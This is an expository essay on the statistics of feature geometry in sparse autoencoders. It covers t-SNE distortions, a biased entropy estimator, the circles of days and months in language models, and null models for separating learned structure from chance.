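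The plot for different numbers of clusters can't easily show whether a finer division would match better, because some comparison measures tend to favour partitions with many clusters when one picks the best match to a reference, according to *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015). A simpler plot in Li and colleagues' appendix avoids clustering. It compares the phi coefficient between each latent and its nearest neighbours by cosine with the phi coefficient for random pairs. Neighbours have higher coefficients, and the difference is larger in layer 12 than in layer 0.

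Both null models break every connection between position and firing, so even an indirect connection, such as one through firing frequency, is enough to reject them. Rare and common latents tend to point towards different parts of the space, and if they also tend to fall into different lobes, the classifier could predict the lobes well by detecting frequency. This is a more serious concern than the second null's use of isotropic directions, because covariance-matched directions drawn without regard to the lobes couldn't predict them either. The frequency-matched shuffle and the frozen-decoder comparison described earlier would both be stricter tests.

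Li and colleagues have good evidence that a feature's position is related to its firing in this autoencoder, which contradicts the assumption that labels are exchangeable. They say they have not explained why the structure forms.

### What a map can and cannot show

Li and colleagues illustrate the lobes with t-SNE, a program that draws two-dimensional maps much like the UMAP ones in Mendel's Apollo Research essay.

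For each point $i$, t-SNE first turns distances into a set of shares that say how strongly each other point counts as a neighbour:

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The program sets each width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a number the user chooses. It then moves the points on the page until a similar table computed from their positions matches the original as closely as possible.

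Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that any map t-SNE can produce, including one with perfectly separated clusters, can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. Adding the same constant to every squared distance shrinks the numerator and every term in the denominator of each share by the same factor, so the shares don't change. The map therefore stays the same even if the constant is so large that all the points are almost equally far apart.

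They also built such an impostor for a real data set, measurements of 2,638 single cells in 50 dimensions. The map of the impostor was practically indistinguishable from the map of the real data, although the impostor's clusters were far weaker. The impostor preserved the order of all the distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours as before, but the differences between the distances were smaller.

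Decoder directions are close to the conditions in which this matters. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so it is close to 2 for most pairs in a nearly orthogonal set. Multiplying every cosine by 0.01 divides all the squared distances by 100 and adds 1.98, which leaves the map unchanged. A group of related latents with cosines of 0.5 could therefore look identical to a group with cosines of 0.005. The weaker copy may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, so 16,384 directions with such small cosines wouldn't fit in 2,304 dimensions, but a few hundred would.

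Small changes in distances can also produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and obtained a variety of clear patterns from which a viewer could not tell that the points were almost equidistant. They chose the changes deliberately, so this doesn't show how often random noise would produce such patterns.

In another experiment, they added a point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. In many dimensions, the centre is closer to most points than they are to one another. Decoder directions, for example, are typically about 1.41 apart but exactly 1 from the origin, so a point at the origin would be the nearest neighbour of nearly every direction.

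A map can hide structure as well as exaggerate it. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives examples of real data with strong clusters that t-SNE fails to show. Tuning t-SNE's settings or using a better optimiser doesn't necessarily help, because a better objective value can come with a worse picture of the clusters.

These proofs are about t-SNE, and it's less clear how far they extend to UMAP. UMAP measures distances relative to each point's nearest neighbour, so it too discards much of the absolute distance information. Bergam and colleagues also cite an argument that both programs often misrepresent neighbourhoods in genetic data. They cite a theoretical result that any map in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbours for almost all inputs.

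Bergam and colleagues cite other work proving that t-SNE does show clusters that are round and far enough apart, so the maps can be informative. They are most useful when the labels come from outside the geometry. Li and colleagues coloured their map by lobes computed only from firing patterns. If position were unrelated to firing, the colours would be mixed at random, however many clumps the program drew, so separate colours are evidence that the two are related. But the size of a clump, or the gap between two clumps, gives almost no information about angles in the original space. Before interpreting the shapes, a researcher should run the same number of covariance-matched random directions through the same program with the same settings.

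### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that the directions come from an isotropic Gaussian distribution. They fitted the power law described earlier to the 100 largest eigenvalues of each layer's autoencoder.

Random directions have unequal eigenvalues too, as the Marchenko–Pastur law describes, but the largest 100 differ very little.

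| Directions | Fitted slope | Ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the 100th |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic null | about −0.03 | 1.1 |
| Layer 0 | −0.24 | 3.0 |
| Layer 12 | −0.47 | 8.7 |
| Layer 24 | −0.25 | 3.2 |

The first row follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, and the last column assumes that the fitted slope describes the eigenvalues exactly. Every layer departs far enough from the isotropic null to reject it without a refined test. However, uneven spread alone does not show whether the directions form clusters or whether their arrangement relates to meaning.

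Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers might act as a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer dimensions. But they found a much weaker power law in the activations than in the decoder directions. A bottleneck in the language model should appear at least as clearly in the activations, so the autoencoder's training may contribute a good deal to the slope.

### Is the cloud clustered beyond its overall shape?

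Li and colleagues looked for structure beyond uneven spread by comparing the entropy of the directions with that of a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. In effect, this Gaussian replaces the isotropic distribution as the null model. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy possible for its covariance. Any shortfall, which they call the clustering entropy, must therefore come from further structure, such as clusters.

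The test used only the 100 leading principal components. If the power law for layer 12 held across all 2,304 dimensions, these components would contain about 18% of the total variance, so the test would miss any clusters that lie mainly in the remaining components.

The Gaussian formula that they print seems to contain an error. The entropy of a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions whose covariance has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ is

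$$H_{\text{Gauss}}=\frac d2\,(1+\ln 2\pi)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\lambda_i$$

Both the preprint and the journal version omit the factor of one half that belongs before the sum. In one dimension, doubling every value should raise the entropy by $\ln 2$, but it multiplies the variance by four, so the printed formula gives an increase of $\ln 4$.

In 100 dimensions, with the fitted slopes, the printed formula would make the Gaussian entropy about 322 nats too low in layer 12 and about 350 nats too low in layers 0 and 24 (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would therefore overstate layer 12's clustering relative to the other two layers by about 28 nats.

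The entropy of the real directions comes from distances between neighbours. If a direction's nearest neighbour is very close, the density there must be high. Lombardi and Pant (2015), in *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator*, give the classical formula for $N$ points:

$$\hat H=\psi(N)-\psi(k)+\ln c_d+\frac dN\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, $\psi$ is the digamma function (close to a logarithm for large numbers), and $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one in $d$ dimensions. Li and colleagues' printed formula omits the $\ln c_d$ term. For Euclidean distances in 100 dimensions, $\ln c_d$ is about −91, so leaving it out would make the estimated entropy about 91 nats too high in every layer.

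A perfectly Gaussian cloud with layer 12's spectrum should have a clustering entropy of 0, but the two formulas as printed would give about −400 nats. Li and colleagues report strong clustering, so their code may well use the correct formulas. The code is public, so this could be checked.

The paper's descriptions of the result also appear to conflict. In the text, the directions are described as strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, but the figure caption refers to reduced clustering entropy in those layers. By the paper's definition, a larger clustering entropy means more clustering, so the caption would make the middle layers the least clustered. The two statements agree if the caption refers to the plain entropy of the directions. But plain entropy also depends on how unevenly the directions spread, so it wouldn't measure clustering alone.

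### The estimator's bias in 100 dimensions

Even with the correct formulas, neighbour distances estimate entropy poorly in so many dimensions. The classical estimator assumes constant density inside the ball that reaches from a point to its neighbour. Lombardi and Pant explain that this assumption leads to an overestimate of the entropy when most of the probability lies in a small part of the ball. They find the problem is worst when there are many dimensions and when the spread differs across dimensions, and both conditions hold here.

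Suppose we draw 16,384 points from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions. A typical point is 10 units from the Gaussian's centre and about 10.8 units from its nearest neighbour. A ball centred on the point and reaching that neighbour therefore includes the Gaussian's centre, where the density is enormously higher, and remote regions where it is practically zero. If the density throughout the ball were the same as at the point, the ball would contain a probability of roughly 100, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

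The resulting estimate is about 14 nats too high. When the eigenvalues fall as they do in layer 12, the error is about 17 nats. By comparison, splitting a Gaussian cloud into two clearly separate groups, six standard deviations apart along one axis, lowers its entropy by less than half a nat relative to a Gaussian with the same covariance.

More data would hardly reduce the bias. *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator* (Delattre and Fournier, 2016) expands the bias in powers of $N^{-2/d}$, so with $d=100$, using 64 times as many directions would shrink the leading factor by only 8%. The random variation of the estimate shrinks much faster, as *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) notes, so an estimate can have narrow error bars and still be badly wrong. *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances*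 (2016) shows that the bias generally prevents the basic estimator from being efficient in as few as four dimensions. The 95% confidence intervals in Li and colleagues' figure are therefore little evidence of whether the entropies are correct.

For a cloud close to Gaussian, the bias makes the directions look less clustered than they are, so it wouldn't create false clustering. But it makes the measured amount of clustering unreliable, and small differences between layers even less reliable.

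A better baseline than the theoretical Gaussian entropy would be the entropy that the same estimator gives for 16,384 random directions with the same covariance, projected onto their own 100 leading components. Much of the estimator's bias would then cancel. If the real directions still had a lower estimated entropy than many such random sets, that would be good evidence of structure beyond uneven spread, but it wouldn't show whether the structure is lobes, a few crowded groups of near-copies, or something else.

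## Circles of days and months, and the search that found them

Li and colleagues tested thousands of decoder directions at once, but the best-known claim of structure concerns only a handful. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found small groups of latents that place the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle, in calendar order. They found these groups by looking through plots of many clusters, so we need to know how often such a search would find something equally striking by chance.

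### From clusters to circles

Engels and colleagues were looking for features that need more than one dimension. They expected an autoencoder to cover such a feature with many latents whose directions lie close together, and searched in three steps:

1. Cluster the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. Run text through the model and rebuild each activation from the latents of one cluster only, skipping tokens on which none of them fires.
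3. Plot the rebuilt activations along pairs of their principal components and look for shapes.

For GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. The autoencoder for Mistral 7B, a larger open model with 4,096-dimensional activations, had 65,536 latents, which was too many for the same algorithm. So they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and counted each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters.

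One GPT-2 cluster showed the seven days in order around a ring, another the twelve months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Two Mistral clusters also showed the days and months, with "winter" between December and January. The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first mostly tracked how strongly the latents fired, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

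### The circle is clearer in activations than in directions

The points in these plots are reconstructed activations, not decoder directions, so their positions also depend on how strongly the latents fire. One reader who plotted the decoder directions of GPT-2's day latents could recover the order of the days, but found it much less obvious. Those latents also tended to fire on several days, with different strengths.

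Latents' firing strengths can produce a circle even when their decoder directions are all at right angles to one another. Suppose there are seven such latents, one for each day of the week, and each fires with strength 1 on its own day and 1/2 on the days before and after. The reconstructed activations then have a cosine of 0.67 for neighbouring days, 0.17 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. They lie exactly on a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components, which account for 81% of the variance.

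The search grouped the real latents because they were close, so they weren't at right angles. But the circle is more direct evidence of where the language model's activations lie than of how the decoder directions are arranged. A claim about feature geometry would need the same order to appear in the Gram matrix.

### Why order is stronger evidence than closeness

We would expect the latents in a cluster to be close together, since the clustering grouped them by closeness. But the clustering used no information about the calendar, so we wouldn't expect it to favour one order of the days or months over another.

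Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 6!/2 = 360 orders, if we ignore the starting point and direction. Twelve months can be arranged in 11!/2 = 19,958,400. If the names were assigned to positions at random, the days would be in calendar order one time in 360, and the months about one time in 20 million.

These odds assume that every order is equally likely, which may make the calendar order seem more surprising than it is. If a model places Saturday next to Sunday but otherwise orders the days at random, only 120 orders are possible. If it groups the months by season but arranges the seasons, and the months within each season, at random, there are 3,888 possible orders. The correct order of the months would still be surprising, but its probability would be one in 3,888 rather than one in 20 million.

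The odds also don't show where the order comes from. Neighbouring months often appear in the same texts, for example, and that alone might put them in order.

### Counting the search

According to one of the authors, the team plotted 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, choosing those whose latents had the highest average cosine similarity to one another. The author listed twelve clusters that might have interesting structure, including numbers arranged by value and a division between "up" and "down". The team also looked at about 2,000 Mistral clusters, but only the days and the months seemed clearly interesting.

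For GPT-2, the team looked at each cluster's first four principal components, which form six planes. A viewer might also accept more than one order as meaningful, such as alphabetical order or order by frequency. The table gives the expected number of accidental matches if every cluster contains either seven or twelve names in random order.

| What counts as a match | Chances to match | Seven names | Twelve names |
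|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar order, in one cluster and one plane chosen beforehand | 1 | 0.003 | 0.00000005 |
| Calendar order, in one cluster and any of six planes | 6 | 0.02 | 0.0000003 |
| Any of ten sensible orders, in any of 500 clusters and six planes | 30,000 | 83 | 0.0015 |
| The same for 2,500 clusters | 150,000 | 417 | 0.0075 |

In random data, a search with flexible standards would find dozens of meaningful-looking rings of seven names, such as the days of the week, but probably no rings of twelve. The circle of months therefore holds up even under the strictest correction.

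The second row applies to the days, because only a cluster that contains the days can show them in calendar order. The 499 clusters about other things add no chances of an accidental match, so its probability is at most 6/360, or one in 60. Finding the same order in both GPT-2 and Mistral lowers the probability to about one in 3,600, if six planes per model is the right count and accidental matches in the two models are independent. The evidence is somewhat weaker if a viewer would also accept a ring with one pair of neighbours swapped, since 8 of the 360 orders would then count as a match instead of one.

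The calendar fixes the order of days and months independently of the plots, so nobody had to write it down before the search. This independent check is weaker for the other shapes. Someone predicting the arrangement of the years 1900 to 1999 would probably have expected a line, so accepting a ring means accepting a second shape. A division between "up" and "down" has no order that could turn out wrong.

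### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is named after the man who looks for his keys under a lamp post because the light is better there. Mendel's essay for Apollo Research gives two reasons to suspect it here. A circle lies in a plane, which makes it very easy to see in a plot, and earlier work on small networks that do modular addition with circles had prepared researchers to notice one. (Modular addition wraps around, as when five days after Friday is Wednesday.)

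Mendel concludes that there is probably much more structure than the circles found so far. That may be true, but the same bias can also make people overconfident about the shapes they do see. One commenter replied that circles should appear whether or not anyone looks for them, because rotation is the natural way to represent addition that wraps around.

Engels and colleagues also plotted phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and saw the points shift towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. They took this as evidence that Mistral represents time continuously around the circle, which the order of the days alone doesn't establish.

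Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B and added a control. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the points about as far as phrases about time did. Explicit clock times moved them by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When the researchers pushed the activation halfway towards the next day, the model's predicted time for an event changed by about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate positions arranged in a circle in calendar order, with nothing meaningful between them.

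### Finding and testing a pattern with the same data

Circular analysis means using the same data to choose a pattern and to test it. For example, it would be circular to test whether the latents in a cluster are unusually close, because they were grouped by closeness. It would also be circular to choose the plane in which a ring looks clearest and then measure how ring-like it is in that plane. Engels and colleagues say that their plots show the components in which the circles are clearest.

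They also scored the GPT-2 clusters automatically, which leaves less to the viewer's judgment. One score measures whether rotating a plot can make its two coordinates independent, and the other measures how much of the cloud fits into a narrow band. Both scores are averages over up to four planes. When the two were combined, the days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. Three clusters picked at random would all rank in the top 28 about one time in 50,000. A different way of combining the scores moved the months down to 105th, and three random clusters would all rank in the top 105 one time in 900.

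These clusters therefore score highly, but several of the clusters ranked above them had no obvious interpretation. Without scores for an untrained network, we can't tell how many clusters would score as highly for reasons unrelated to learned concepts.

There are three good remedies for circular analysis:

- **A statistic stated beforehand.** Gupta and colleagues computed the shortest closed route through the average activations of the seven days, using every dimension of the activation space. For every ring they fitted, in three language models, this route followed the calendar. There is no plane to choose, so the chance of an accidental match is one in 360 per model.
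- **Held-out data.** They also collected nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day, used a third of them to find the plane of the circle, and analysed the rest. The context before a day's name tended to shift all seven days together. After they subtracted this shift, the held-out activations formed seven distinct clusters.
- **The same search on null data.** For the days, one could shuffle the names, choose the best plane again and repeat this for all 360 orders. To test the whole procedure, one could run it on an autoencoder trained on a re-randomised language model, like those of Heap and colleagues.

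Isotropic random directions would be too easy a null to reject in the Mistral search. Among 65,536 such directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.10. The procedure cuts all links with a cosine below 0.5, so it would return no clusters.

### Moving an activation around the circle

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the position on the circle affects a model's answers. They used 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, although it has the circles too.

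They took the activations at the day token, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its place on a circle. They then moved an activation to a different day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in it with the average over all prompts. Each prompt about days had six alternative days, which gave 294 interventions, and each prompt about months had eleven alternative months, which gave 1,584.

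In early layers, moving the point changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Moving the point also usually worked better than replacing only the five components. The second comparison isn't quite fair, because replacing only the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and that could still carry information about the original day.

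The interventions show that a position on the fitted circle is enough to determine which day the model uses as the one in the prompt. They are weaker evidence that the days naturally form a circle, because the probe is flexible enough to fit other orders well too. If all five components varied with the day, a probe fitted to a random order of the days would explain, on average, five sixths of the variance in their assigned positions. Engels and colleagues describe no intervention with a shuffled order.

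A second experiment avoids most of this problem by fitting the probe in the plane that the autoencoder search had already found in layer 8 of Mistral. Because a plane has only two dimensions, a random order would explain just a third of the variance on average. The search had not used these prompts, and the days formed a circle in the plane again. After the intervention, the new answer scored on average 2.01 higher than the original, compared with 2.58 higher for the five-component probe. A gap of 2.01 means odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the new answer.

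When they used both layer 8 probes at layer 6, the five-component probe had almost no effect, while the gap for the autoencoder's plane was 2.32. The search therefore seems to have found something more stable across layers than the five-component probe did.

A model can use the circle to read which day a prompt mentions without calculating by rotating around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same circles in Llama 3.1 8B at the token for the day or month. But the model combines the two inputs at a later token, where the circle for the answer appears only after the calculation. When they transplanted part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model often answered "February", because 14 is two more than 12 and February is the second month. The model apparently adds ordinary numbers first, then converts the sum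 to a month. This weakens the argument that circles should appear because rotation is the natural way to do such addition.

### An automated search with a null run

Later searches can replace the human viewer with an algorithm, which makes it practical to run the same search on null data. Levinson (2026) did this on a small scale in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. Levinson looked for simplices in which each corner represents a possible state of the text, such as first-person or third-person writing, and positions between the corners represent uncertainty about which state applies. Earlier work had found such shapes in small networks trained on artificial sequences.

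Levinson grouped the 16,384 latents of a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder by the subspaces their directions span, and fitted simplices to the activations rebuilt from each group. Thirteen groups passed the geometric screening. For comparison, Levinson divided the same latents at random into groups of the same sizes, and three of these passed. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, the chance that at least 13 of the 16 passing groups would be real is about 1%.

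This is fairly good evidence that the real groups differ from random ones, but random regrouping changes many things at once. Latents in a random group have unrelated directions and mostly fire on unrelated text. The result therefore doesn't show that the real groups form simplices for any reason beyond their latents being closely related.

The main test was whether a position in the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the group does. Levinson ran it separately on samples near the corners and samples in the interior. Five of the 13 real groups passed at least one version and none of the three null groups did, which Levinson calls the central result. But five groups picked at random from the 16 would all be real 29% of the time. Levinson also writes in the caption of the results table that one null group passed on interior samples, although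 the table and the text show none. If the caption is right, the null groups passed at about the same rate as the real ones (one in three, compared with five in 13).

The p-values for individual groups, some below $10^{-15}$, don't make up for the small number of null groups. Each comes from comparing predictions for 50 tokens, and $2^{-50}$ is about $9 \times 10^{-16}$, so the smallest values mean that all 50 comparisons went the same way. The comparisons aren't independent because they use the same samples of text. Beating the best single latent may also just show that two latents together carry more information than one, which doesn't require a simplex.

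In another test, Levinson pushed activations towards a chosen corner and checked whether the model's text changed to match. The null groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and most of the real groups tested fell in the same range. Without the null run, the real groups' scores could easily have been mistaken for confirmation. A hundred random regroupings instead of one would have produced roughly 300 null groups, enough to estimate how often each result occurs by chance.

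### What the rarity of circles shows

The search found only three clear rings among 500 GPT-2 clusters and two among about 2,000 Mistral clusters. The order within these rings is still unlikely to be accidental, however many other clusters look shapeless. But the low yield limits how far we can generalise from them. Unlike most concepts, days and months have a fixed cyclic order.

The yield is also a poor estimate of how much structure the network contains. Engels and colleagues say that they might have failed to interpret some shapes, that most shapes might need more than two dimensions, or that the clustering might have missed some. Goodfire considers curved geometry abundant in neural networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier findings that a group of latents can span the space containing a curved shape instead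 of tiling the shape itself.

The Mistral search would often miss such a group. Four latents are enough for a circle, but each lies at right angles to its neighbours, so the search would cut every link between them. If the latents are evenly spaced, there must be at least six for neighbours to reach the threshold of 0.5.

The low yield shows that latents with similar directions seldom form an obvious shape in a flat plot. Circles can't account for much of the non-random arrangement of decoder directions, including the link between position and firing that Li and colleagues measured across a whole autoencoder.

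Shapes newly found by eye are also less reliable when real ones are rare. Suppose one cluster in 500 has a real shape, which viewers always recognise, and viewers wrongly see a shape in 1% of the other clusters. Among 2,000 clusters, they would report 4 real shapes and about 20 false ones.

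## Where real structure can come from, and whether the model uses it

If the decoder directions still depart from chance after we match their covariance, retrain the autoencoder from new random starts, and compare it with one trained on an untrained language model, the cause is probably something the language model learned. The pattern may come from the text, because features that occur together can end up with related directions. It may instead come from computation, because storing a quantity the network needs, such as an angle or a latitude, puts features in order. In both cases, we still wouldn't know whether later layers benefit from the arrangement.

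### Interference that supplies the answer

The small autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, which compress a record of which words occur in a passage, show how text statistics can arrange features. Each of the $d$ words is a known feature with value $f_i$, and has a learned vector $w_i$ in $m$ dimensions. The autoencoder adds up the vectors of the words that are present and reads each word back with a dot product:

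$$\hat f_i=\sigma\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the word's own contribution, the sum is the interference from other words, and $b_i$ is a bias. In the usual account of superposition, the interference is noise, and a negative bias followed by a ReLU removes it. The output for each word must then come entirely from its own contribution, so $\|w_i\|^2$ must be close to 1.

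Now take a linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU, and measure every feature from its mean so that the bias drops out. If we write $\varepsilon_i=f_i-\hat f_i$ for the reconstruction error, rearranging the formula gives

$$\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j=(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,f_i-\varepsilon_i$$

When the reconstruction is perfect, the interference equals the part of $f_i$ that the word's own vector doesn't supply. This is the constructive interference described earlier.

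For example, suppose the twelve months have to share two dimensions, and their values in any passage follow a single wave around the year, high in one season and low in the opposite one. The best linear autoencoder spaces the months evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. A month's dot product is 0.14 with the next month, 0 with the month three places away and −0.17 with the opposite month. Its own vector supplies one sixth of its reconstruction, and the other eleven months supply the rest. If all twelve values rise by the same amount, which doesn't fit the wave, the contributions cancel and the reconstruction misses the rise.

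Weight decay also favours this shared arrangement, because it needs much smaller weights. The best linear autoencoder projects the data onto $m$ directions, so the squared lengths of all the word vectors add up to exactly $m$. If the autoencoder instead filters out interference with a ReLU, every word it represents needs a vector of about length one, so the total can reach about $d$. With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is 200 for the linear autoencoder and up to about 10,000 for the ReLU one.

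A tight bottleneck has the same effect. With few dimensions, each word overlaps with so many others that a ReLU can't filter out all the interference, but a few shared directions can capture much of what related words have in common. Real text varies along more than $m$ directions, so some error always remains. The two mechanisms can work together, with the overlap between correlated words helping to reconstruct them and the ReLU removing interference that doesn't help.

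### What the word autoencoders learned

This training produces the clusters of related words described earlier, and it also arranges the months in a circle. In WikiText-103, "January" shares passages with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". Principal component analysis of the raw word records places the months in a circle even before training. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle in the weights of a 1,000-dimensional ReLU autoencoder, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with.

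They call it linear superposition when a linear decoder can recover features even though their directions overlap. For the months, a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.98$). This is weaker evidence for constructive interference than it seems, because their definition of overlap requires only a nonzero dot product, which almost any set of directions satisfies. A linear decoder should easily recover twelve frequent words in 1,000 dimensions even if their directions are nearly at right angles.

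The word "Beatles" is better evidence. When it was the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructed it with an $R^2$ near zero. On real passages, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an $R^2$ above 0.5. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", but that percentage is not very informative, because a word that the autoencoder reconstructs as roughly zero on its own can hardly get worse. $R^2$ is more informative because it also counts the passages without "Beatles", where false alarms from random interference would have lowered it. The related words must therefore have supplied real information.

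In an 800-dimensional autoencoder, with an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5, only the 522 most frequent of the 10,000 words were in linear superposition. Another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder, and more than half of the words were in neither group.

The structure also fades as the autoencoder gets wider, and it fades at different widths for different words. The months moved towards right angles to each other while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered shape. A language model may have far more features per dimension than these autoencoders had words per dimension, so on this account many of its features should remain in the crowded regime. The result also means that two models trained on the same text can have different geometry just because one is wider.

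Features can have clear geometry even when the network represents them poorly as individuals. Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 still formed clusters by meaning. The autoencoder had apparently learned which region a word belonged to before it had the capacity to distinguish it from its neighbours.

These experiments used a linear autoencoder and inputs with a single word as comparisons, but neither is a null model for the clusters. A suitable test would shuffle each word's occurrences among the passages, independently of the other words, and then retrain the model. This would keep each word's frequency but destroy its correlations with other words. If clusters remained, word frequency or the training procedure would have to explain them. The experiment on artificial data with a built-in ring comes closer to such a test, because the correlations in that data determined the order in advance.

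### A circle without the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from a simple assumption, that how often two months occur near each other depends only on the time between them. They work with word-embedding models, which learn from the table

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

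where $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_iP_j$ is what that frequency would be if they were unrelated.

Under this assumption, each month's row in the table is the previous month's row shifted by one place. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave with a period of one year gives the same wave with a different height. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the matching sine wave, with the same eigenvalue. The embeddings use these eigenvectors as coordinates, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly as months get further apart, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, and plotting the cosine against the sine puts the months on a circle in calendar order.

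Years don't repeat in a cycle, but the same kind of calculation gives an open loop for them instead of a straight line. We should therefore expect some curvature in how the years of the twentieth century are arranged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and uses it to explain why embeddings of musical chords form the circle of fifths.

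Karkada and colleagues then removed the apparent cause of the circle, the entries for pairs of months, from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia. They computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the remaining entries, and the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left "May" out of this analysis). Other seasonal words co-occur with particular months, such as "ski" with "December" and "beach" with "August", so the table still contained information about the time of year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, which shows that adding just any words doesn't produce a circle.

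The circle survives the deletion because many words contribute to it. In the paper's model, the eigenvalue for the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The deletion changes only the $12^2$ entries for pairs of months, so it has little effect when there are enough seasonal words.

Two latents that never fire together can still lie close because both fire with the same other latents. The latents for base64 digits and letters, which rarely share a token, may be close for this reason. This complicates the hypothesis that positions are random given co-occurrence. The co-occurrence-matched null described earlier sets each cosine using only the two latents' own co-occurrence, so it would leave this closeness unexplained. A better null would use embeddings computed from the whole co-occurrence table, with as many dimensions as the language model has. Their angles could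 then be compared with those between the real latents.

### Circles and maps without correlated inputs

Networks also form circles when their inputs are uncorrelated. To explain these circles, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether the current token is the word "cat". A value-coding feature is a number that a linear function can read off, such as a city's latitude or the sine of an angle.

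For presence-coding features, one feature's position need not be related to another's, so any order must come from correlations and a shortage of dimensions. For value-coding features, the shape is a plot of the stored numbers. If a network stores latitude and longitude, plotting the two gives a map, even with plenty of dimensions and no superposition.

Two small networks illustrate this. One learned modular addition. It received two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Networks can solve this task by treating each number as an angle, because the sine and cosine of a sum of two angles can be calculated from the sines and cosines of the two angles. The other network received two of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and had to choose which of eight directions led from one to the other. In both tasks, each pair appeared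 only once, so the inputs had no correlations that could have arranged the numbers or the cities.

Both networks learned the expected values. In the city network, a linear probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so overfitting can't explain the result.

Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of the learned embeddings and measured accuracy.

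| What remains of the embeddings | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding subspace | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Random guessing would give 12.5% accuracy on the city task and 0.9% on the sums. The value-coding subspace makes up less than a tenth of the dimensions, yet nearly all the accuracy depends on it. The remaining dimensions also contribute, since removing them raised the loss on the city task from 0.05 to 0.29.

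These networks use the arrangement, because they calculate the answer from positions on the map. The second row of the table may partly reflect low variance, since removing directions with little variance does little harm whatever they represent. A stricter control would remove other directions along which the embeddings vary as much as they do along the map's.

### Telling correlations from computation in a language model

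When features form a recognisable shape, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape reflects how the features co-occur. If it does, as for the months in Wikipedia, correlations and compression explain it. If the shape appears even though the inputs are uncorrelated, as for the cities, the network has learned values that its task requires. They leave applying this test to more complex, realistic settings to future work.

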